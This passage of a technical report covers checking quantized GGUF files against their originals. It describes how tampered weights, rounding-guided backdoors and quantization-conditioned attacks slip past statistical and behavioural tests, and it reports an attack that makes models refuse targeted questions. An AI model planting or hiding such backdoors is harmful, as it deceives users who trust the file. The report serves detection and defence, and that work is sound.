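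But steps vary in size. A block whose weights are all close together has a small scale, so a one-step edit there barely moves the weight. In the 1.5B model, such an edit would move about 4.7 million weights (0.43% of those stored as Q4_K) by less than 0.1 standard deviations. When the researchers edited only such weights, none of their tests detected the changes. This restriction also limits the attacker's influence, since the total change to the weights was four to eight times smaller than with the same number of randomly placed edits.

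A quantizer could also alter the scales, which moves every weight in a block by less than a step. Liu and Tsai tried raising all the Q4_K scales by the same percentage. Their tests did not detect a 0.5% increase, which made perplexity only 0.29% worse. The tests did detect a 2% increase, which made the model useless by raising its perplexity above a million. The experiment covered only uniform changes, and someone who adjusted individual scales for a purpose might achieve more.

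### How many edits can hide?

The simplest test counts the weights that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Some weights differ this much even between untampered files, because a small change in the scale occasionally makes a weight round to the next code. Among the weights that differed between the two untampered Q4_K_M files, 1% differed by at least 0.26 standard deviations, about as much as a typical one-step edit changes a weight.

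The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a few edits from honest differences. Liu and Tsai define the detection floor as the smallest share of edited weights that the test can reliably tell from honest variation. They count detection as reliable if a tampered tensor scores higher than an honest one at least 99% of the time in each of five trials. The table gives the results when the verifier knows which two build environments are involved.

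| Quantization type | Median size of a one-step edit | Honest differences above 0.1 | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27 | 0.018% of weights | 0.02% of weights |
| Q5_K | 0.13 | at most 0.002% | 0.005% |
| Q6_K | 0.06 | at most 0.002% | 0.05% |

Q6_K has the highest floor, even though its untampered files hardly differ. Its steps are so fine that most one-step edits fall below 0.1, so the test doesn't count them. These edits also change the model less.

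A verifier rarely knows the quantizer's build environment, and the differences between untampered builds vary widely with the pair of environments compared. Between the two ARM builds, 0.018% of the Q4_K weights differed by more than 0.1. With an importance matrix the figure was 0.034%, and between the reference file and an x86 build that used all the processor's features it was 0.13% to 0.19%. A verifier who has to allow for all of these must accept any file in which up to 0.19% of the weights differ by more than 0.1. With that limit, the test flagged every model in which the researchers had edited at least 0.2% of the weights at random.

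The 1.5B model has about 1.1 billion weights stored as Q4_K, so an attacker could make about two million random one-step edits without exceeding the limit. If the verifier knows the two environments but can't reproduce the quantizer's build, the number falls to about 200,000. A verifier who can reproduce the build can compare hashes instead of using the test. The two-million figure assumes that the attacker's build introduces few differences apart from the edits, because those differences also count toward the limit.

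The test does give some information about files that nobody has managed to reproduce, such as bartowski's Q4_K_M version of the same 1.5B model. In that file, 0.13% of the weights differed by more than 0.1 from the researchers' own rebuild, which is within the range for honest builds and close to the result for the x86 build. A build on an unknown but ordinary computer would explain this difference well. The result doesn't rule out a small number of edits, though nothing else about the file suggests any.

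### Catching a few large edits

A test that counts changed weights will miss tampering that changes only a few by a large amount, so Liu and Tsai also looked at the largest single change in the model. Across their untampered Q4_K files, it never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. When they moved one weight's code as far as it would go, the largest change was between 2.40 and 2.52, and with five such edits it was at least 2.57.

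The two tests work well together, since many small edits raise the count and a few large ones raise the maximum. But in the second test, the smallest result for a single edited weight was less than 2% above the largest result for an untampered file, so an untampered file from another build environment could easily fail. Raising the limit to prevent this would let some single edits pass.

All these edits were random. Edits chosen to produce a particular change in the model's answers evaded every statistic the researchers tried.

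The number or size of the edits is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) changed how GGUF models behaved by flipping a single well-chosen bit, though they used a hardware attack on the computer's memory and did not publish an altered file.

### Backdoors made by rounding

The best-known attack of this kind is rounding-guided backdoor injection. The quantization tool rounds some weights to the second-nearest code instead of the nearest. Each change looks like an ordinary rounding error, but together they add a backdoor that wasn't in the original model.

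In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on three image classifiers and on BERT, a small, older language model. The trigger was a patch in the corner of a picture or a short phrase at the start of a text. The attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present. The table compares some of the results with those from ordinary quantization.

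| Model and test | Success, 4 bits | Change in accuracy, 4 bits | Success, 8 bits | Change in accuracy, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 87.8% | −0.2 points | 35.1% | −3.2 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet images | 78.5% | +0.4 points | 95.3% | −32.9 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 images | 100.0% | −0.9 points | 83.6% | −0.4 points |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 images | 100.0% | +0.9 points | 99.2% | −0.3 points |
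| BERT, film reviews (SST-2) | 100.0% | −0.3 points | 99.2% | −0.8 points |

At 4 bits the attack usually succeeded, with little or no loss of accuracy. At 8 bits the steps are finer, so rounding the wrong way changes each weight less. On the two older image classifiers, the attack then tended to fail more often or to damage the model so badly that a user would notice. ViT and BERT, both transformers like today's chat models, remained vulnerable at 8 bits.

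Chen and colleagues imagine an attacker inserting the malicious code into a quantization tool or an online conversion service. An honest volunteer could then publish backdoored files for months without knowing. Anyone who rebuilt such a file with a clean copy of the tool would get different bytes, but someone using the same compromised copy might get a match. Rebuilders therefore have good reason to compile the tool themselves.

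The 2025 attack doesn't carry over directly to large language models, but the same group adapted the idea in a later attack that alters the quantized weights more directly (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *LLMQuA*). They report that it made language models refuse more than 90% of the questions it targeted, with little change in their general performance. In another test, it cut the accuracy of models that screen harmful content by up to 67.9% on examples they had previously judged correctly. Many of the defences the group tried either failed to detect the attack reliably or made the model much more resource-intensive to run.

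Liu and Tsai name rounding-guided injection as a natural attack to try against their statistics, but they tested only a simpler kind of targeted edit, so it is unknown how a file made with this attack would score. An attack that rounds a large share of the weights the wrong way might well exceed the limit, since the published versions of the attack weren't designed to stay below it.

As a defence, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals to find differences larger than rounding should cause. This could work well for k-quants, because the tool sets the scale first and then gives each weight the nearest code. A verifier with the original weights could take the scales from the published file and check whether each code is the nearest. In an honest build, only near-ties should fail this check. But an attacker could also adjust the scales to make the altered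 codes look correct.

### Checking only part of the file

When honest rebuilds match exactly, a checker might try to save work by rebuilding only a random sample of the file. The idea comes from online storage. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) showed how a customer can check that a storage company still has a file by asking about random blocks, without downloading the whole file.

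Liu and Tsai apply the same argument to quantized models. Suppose a file has $N$ superblocks, a dishonest quantizer has altered $m$ of them, and a verifier rebuilds $k$ chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered superblock is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \;\ge\; 1-e^{-km/N}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ checks miss. For a 95% chance of success, it is enough to make $e^{-km/N}$ equal to 0.05, which gives

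$$k=\frac{N}{m}\ln 20\approx 3\,\frac{N}{m}$$

The 1.1 billion Q4_K weights in the 1.5B model form about 4.3 million superblocks of 256 weights each. If 1,000 superblocks are altered, the verifier needs about 12,900 checks (3 × 4.3 million ÷ 1,000). When very few superblocks are altered, the exact formula gives a lower figure than this shortcut.

| Altered superblocks | Random checks for a 95% chance | Share of the superblocks |
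|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | about 12,900 | 0.3% |
| 10 | about 1.1 million | 26% |
| 1 | about 4.1 million | 95% |

Checking a small sample of superblocks can detect widespread tampering, but it is very unlikely to catch a single altered superblock. A careful attacker who needs only a few edits can confine them to a few superblocks, where sampling is least likely to find them.

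The verifier must also know that the original weights used in each check are genuine. If the provider published a single hash for the whole full-precision file, checking even a small part requires downloading the whole file, about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. Quantizing the whole model then takes little extra work, so Liu and Tsai prefer a full rebuild wherever one is possible.

Sampling doesn't solve the original problem either. If untampered builds differ, some untampered superblocks will also fail the check, and the verifier still has to judge whether the differences look suspicious.

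### What a suspicious result means

A file that fails these tests isn't necessarily malicious. The honest comparisons used the right original weights and, if one was used, the right importance matrix. If a quantizer mistakenly linked to the wrong matrix or named the wrong parent model, the rebuilt file could differ far more than it would with a different compiler.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of how to find backdoors by examining weights, supports similar caution. Its control model had undergone only harmless retraining but also had unusual weights, and the study concludes that such anomalies don't establish malicious intent. Overall similarity didn't rule out a backdoor either. A backdoored version of Phi-2 stayed close to the clean model overall, but one row of its weights had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

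Statistical tests are therefore most useful for deciding which mismatches to investigate. A hub could run them on thousands of files and ask the quantizers of the worst-scoring ones for their exact inputs. The tests can't replace an exact rebuild as proof that a file is faithful, because a file with targeted edits could still pass. Neither method would catch an attack already in the original weights.

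The limits of 0.19% and 2.36 also need checking on other models before anyone relies on them. Liu and Tsai derived them from one Qwen2.5 model and six pairs of Q4_K files. Even without tampering, a different model family or an unusual compiler could produce larger differences than any of those pairs showed.

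## How can a quantized model be tested against its original?

A tester can run both models on the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next token, or give both the same tasks and compare the results. These tests find files that don't work, including some that match an exact rebuild. They are unlikely to find a backdoor unless the tester happens to use its trigger. People who don't want to rely on a stranger's file can sometimes get one from the model provider, or make their own.

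### Perplexity, divergence and logits

At each step, a model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The most direct test gives both models the same prompt and compares their logits one by one. This test suits checking a conversion to a 16-bit GGUF file, which should leave the logits nearly the same. Quantization changes all the logits a little, so the tester needs a way to summarise the differences.

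Perplexity uses only the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next in a sample text. If $p_i$ is that probability for the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to two correct tokens has a perplexity of 4 on them, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

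Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original model gives token $x$ the probability $P(x)$ and the quantized model gives it $Q(x)$, the divergence at that position is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero if the two models agree completely. Suppose the sample text is "The soup was hot" and the models have read the first three words.

| Next word | Original | Quantized |
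|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cold | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| salty | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both models gave the correct word a probability of 0.50, so both have a perplexity of 2 here. They also agree on the likeliest word. But the quantized model would call the soup salty four times as often, and the divergence reveals this:

$$0.50\ln 1+0.40\ln 4+0.10\ln\tfrac14\approx 0.42$$

### What llama.cpp provides

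llama.cpp has tools for all three comparisons. llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example* is a set of scripts for developers who are adding support for a new model. They run the original in its own software and save the logits, then convert it to GGUF, run the converted model and compare. Only after this check do they quantize the model and measure its perplexity.

llama.cpp's *Perplexity* describes the tool for quantized files. The tester first runs the 16-bit model over a sample, usually the Wikipedia text known as Wikitext-2, and saves its logits. For Llama 3 these take up 37 GiB, because the file holds a score for every possible token at every position. The tester then runs the quantized model over the same text, and the tool reports the average divergence and how often the two models favour the same token. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, quantized without an importance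 matrix.

| File type | Increase in perplexity | Average divergence | Same likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.04% | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Q6_K | 0.3% | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 2.8% | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 56% | 0.445 | 71.1% |

Quantization degraded the older Llama 2 7B less. At Q2_K it matched its original on 85.6% of tokens, so a tester can't judge one model by another's results. Averages also hide large changes at single tokens. In the Q4_K_M file of Llama 3, about one correct token in a thousand lost at least 56 percentage points of probability.

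The measured divergence also depends on the test text. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* argues that short Wikipedia passages are easy for a quantized model. Its test uses about 250,000 tokens of code, chats, tool calls, scientific questions, non-Latin scripts and long documents, and gives higher divergences. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) used this method to rank 87 files from seven uploaders.

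A comparison can mislead if its reference differs from the original model. localbench uses Unsloth's 16-bit GGUF files as its reference, so if Unsloth had altered one of them, a faithful quantization of the provider's weights would look worse than a copy of the altered model. Testers use substitutes for the original because running it takes a lot of compute. In *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a quantizer thanks a community member for running the 16-bit model, which would probably have taken the quantizer days. Another volunteer published *Qwen3.8-27B Q8_0 Reference Logits for KLD* so that others wouldn't have to run the reference model themselves, but the logits come from an 8-bit copy.

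### How much does honest quantization change a model?

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compares thirteen quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same five benchmarks. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures how often six models refused harmful requests before and after quantization, with another language model as the judge. Where no 16-bit version was available, the second study used the most precise copy as the baseline.

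| File type | Average benchmark score (Kurt) | School maths score (Kurt) | Largest change in refusals, any model (Kadadekar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 69.5% | 77.6% | – |
| Q8_0 | 69.4% | 77.5% | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 69.2% | 78.2% | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 69.4% | 78.5% | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 69.1% | 77.4% | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 65.5% | 68.3% | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | not tested | not tested | 16.4 points |

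The changes down to Q4_K_M are small enough that some could be due to chance. The maths score rises at 5 and 6 bits, but Kurt advises against reading this as a real improvement. The loss is clear at Q3_K_S and largest in maths, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Perplexity predicts such losses only roughly. Three of Kurt's 5-bit versions had the same perplexity, 7.43, but maths scores from 75.7% to 79.1%.

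A quantized model can score well on benchmarks and still refuse less often than its original. At Q2_K, Qwen2.5 7B scored 2.4 points higher on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 12.3 points. Kadadekar found that refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of eleven 4-bit files made with AWQ or GPTQ, while text quality held steady or improved.

Some reported safety losses are partly measurement errors. Many studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that one model family used curly apostrophes, which the search didn't recognise. Across eight small models in a non-GGUF 4-bit format, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points as measured by an improved phrase search, but after calibration against human labels, the rise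 in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points.

Even when the measurement is sound, harmful compliance can rise or fall after quantization. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, mostly in a 4-bit format for Apple's MLX software. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) at 16 bits but only 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different test, where Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5 3B continued with harmful content more often at 4 bits (24.2%) than at 16 bits (18.0%).

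To find out why, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same size. These had almost no effect on compliance on average, so the shifts came from the particular errors from quantization. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M makes different errors, and it produced no significant shift in either model. Kaya did not test files made with an importance matrix. Since a matrix changes the rounding, two untampered Q4_K_M files of the same model might differ in how often they refuse.

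A perplexity check could miss such a shift. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B, the model's predictions of ordinary text were almost unchanged, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. Checking a handful of prompts by hand doesn't work either, because even 8-bit copies, whose overall compliance rates did not change significantly, switched between complying and not complying on 3% to 10% of prompts. A tester therefore needs several hundred prompts, and an 8-bit copy to show how much variation is normal.

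### Broken files in an official library

Patodiya started with a much simpler test of whether 327 GGUF files, 305 of them from Ollama's official library, worked at all. The test has 15 easy programming tasks, and 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had each solved all of them. A file failed if it solved at most two tasks while more precise versions of the same model solved at least eight. Patodiya then gave the seven failing files 164 tasks. Six of the files solved none, and the other solved six.

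The seven files that failed were four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. All were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, but 41 similar files in the library did not fail. The settings that broke the 3B Qwen model did not break the 1.5B version, so the library's operators could not have predicted the failures from the settings alone. Patodiya also retested 66 files that had passed and found none broken.

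Liu and Tsai say the study found "silently defective official builds." That was the first write-up's conclusion, and Patodiya corrected it after reproducing five of the seven builds exactly. Under Liu and Tsai's scheme, rebuilders would have reported a match for files that can't complete a one-line program.

Measuring perplexity would have identified the five. Their perplexity on Wikitext-2 was between 27 and 5,700 times that of the 16-bit model, while that of the 4-bit versions was about 5% higher. A cutoff is harder to set, because a 3-bit version that Patodiya made with an importance matrix had six times the original's perplexity and still solved 76 of the 164 tasks.

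Comparing a file only with others from the same packager can hide a fault they all share. All twelve of the library's versions of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B did badly, including the 16-bit one, which solved 16 of 164 tasks (about 10%). The model's developers report 65.2% on a similar test with their own prompts. The twelve files are among 26 in the library that lack the text-splitting setting, but the other 14 work, so the cause is uncertain. The screen counted a file as a failure only if a more precise version of the same model solved at least eight of the 15 tasks. None did, so the screen did not count these files as failures.

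*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested 216 files from Ollama and Unsloth and also found some that had lost nearly all ability. According to Patodiya, these included the same 2-bit Phi-3.5-mini file.

### Faults that quantizers found and fixed

Quantizers also find faults by testing their own files. On 12 April 2026, QuantPasture announced in *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF* (2026) the removal of a new Q4_K_M file because the perplexity and divergence tests had returned "nan" ("not a number"). Unsloth traced the problem to a single tensor and a calculation in llama.cpp that produced numbers too large to store. The tensor failed at 4 and 5 bits in the k-quant types, even though some smaller versions worked. Three days after the removal, QuantPasture uploaded a working file with that tensor at 6 bits.

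The error appeared only at the 32nd chunk of the test text, so someone who tried a few short prompts could easily have missed it.

Sometimes a quantized model differs from its original because the original had a bug. Willison's *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* describes stray end-of-turn markers in the replies of Microsoft's Phi-4. A bug in the tokenizer settings that Microsoft released caused them, and the chat template had a smaller bug. Unsloth published GGUF files with both corrected. Similarly, danielhanchen uploaded a changed template for GLM-4.7 with the label "Unsloth template fixes". In such cases the quantized copy may be better than the original, and a tester who treats every difference as damage would reject it.

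### What the tests miss

A backdoor that waits for a trigger has little effect on an average. Suppose a test uses 250,000 tokens and a backdoor disturbs ten of them, adding 5 to the divergence each time. The average rises by

$$\frac{10\times 5}{250{,}000}=0.0002$$

A benign Q4_K_M quantization of Llama 3 8B had an average KL divergence of 0.031 from the original, so a small increase caused by a backdoor would go unnoticed. If the test sample doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoor may add almost nothing. Checking the tokens whose probabilities changed most doesn't help much either, because with the same benign quantization, one correct token lost nearly 99 percentage points of probability.

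Liu and Tsai made a targeted change that would be just as hard to detect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they edited only the numbers that represent one word, moving each by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second attempt changed a factual answer, but a third, with "two plus two equals", failed. Liu and Tsai did not measure the effect on perplexity or divergence, but changing one word out of some 150,000 would probably have little effect on the average.

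These tests can also miss a malicious chat template. Wikitext-2 is plain text, so llama.cpp's usual test doesn't involve the template. localbench formats its conversations with the template from the official release and ignores the one in the GGUF file. This makes the comparison of weights fair, but a file with a hidden instruction in its template would score as well as a clean one. The template needs to be compared separately with the provider's.

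Behavioural tests have an advantage over rebuilding in detecting quantization-conditioned attacks. The original and quantized models behave differently in such an attack, so comparing them can reveal it if the tester measures the right behaviour. The Llama 3.1 8B that Egashira and colleagues prepared for such an attack lost about one point on a general knowledge test when quantized, while its rate of secure code fell from 99.9% to 20.0%. Anyone who plans to use a model for programming should compare the security of its code before and after quantization.

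Automatic backdoor detectors look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, but there seem to be no published detection rates for backdoored GGUF weights. Harmless retraining can also produce unusual weights, so they are weak evidence of a backdoor even at full precision, and quantization adds rounding errors. Chen and colleagues found many existing defences unreliable or resource-intensive against their attack on quantized models. Scanning the full-precision original wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest quantizer adds one later, and a quantization-conditioned attack is designed to stay dormant until the model is quantized.

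### Avoiding a stranger's file

A user has three ways to avoid depending on an unknown quantizer. The table compares them for Llama 3.1 8B at Q4_K_M, using Kurt's file sizes and a connection of 100 megabits per second.

| Source of the file | Download | Memory to make it | Time | Whom the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own GGUF | 4.9 GB | None | About 7 minutes | Provider and hub |
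| User's own quantization | 16 GB | Up to about 16 GB | About 21 minutes, plus conversion and quantization | Provider, hub and llama.cpp's tools |
| GGUF-my-repo | 4.9 GB | None | Conversion online, then about 7 minutes | Provider, Hugging Face's service and llama.cpp's tools |

In every case the user also has to trust the runtime.

If the provider publishes its own quantized file, that is the easiest choice, because no outside quantizer is involved and the provider knows how the model should behave. Qwen's own Q2_K and Q3_K_M files of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 102 and 125 of Patodiya's 164 tasks, while the versions in Ollama's official library at the same levels solved none. Four low-bit levels failed in the library, and Qwen published files for only two of them. Users should still check which account a file comes from, because "official" in the library's name means that Ollama chose the file,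 and the provider may have had no part in making it. Providers also make mistakes, as Microsoft did with Phi-4.

Users who quantize the model themselves avoid relying on an outside quantizer, who could have edited the weights or template. llama.cpp's instructions involve installing some Python packages and running two commands, one to convert the model and one to quantize it. The user needs about 37 GB of disk space for the original model, the 16-bit GGUF file and the quantized file. llama.cpp's guide recommends enough memory to load the whole model, but the quantization tool can process one tensor at a time and may need less.

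At 4 bits the user can skip the importance matrix. For Llama 3 8B, a matrix reduced the average divergence of the Q4_K_M file only from 0.031 to 0.028, according to llama.cpp. At 2 or 3 bits, a small model may not work at all without one, and Patodiya notes that the tool doesn't require one for Q2_K or the 3-bit k-quants. Making a matrix means running the full-precision model over sample text. Patodiya used 51,200 tokens, which would take about 11 minutes at the speed Kurt measured on a server with 96 processor cores, and much longer on a laptop without a graphics card.

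People who quantize a model themselves also have to test it and fix any faults. They can add noise to the weights before quantizing, which weakens some quantization-conditioned attacks. Without such a defence, quantizing a model prepared for such an attack activates the harmful behaviour no matter who quantizes it.

GGUF-my-repo suits people who lack the disk space or patience to quantize a model themselves. Hugging Face's computers download the original and quantize it, so the user downloads only the finished file. The user trusts a company whose hub they already rely on instead of an unknown volunteer. They must also trust the service's copy of llama.cpp, which changes so often that the same request may run different code a day later. An attacker who compromised that copy could alter many people's files at once.

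That protection applies only to files the user has requested. The card in someone else's repository may list GGUF-my-repo as the tool that made the file, but the uploader can edit the card and replace the file afterwards, so anyone who downloads it still has to trust the uploader.
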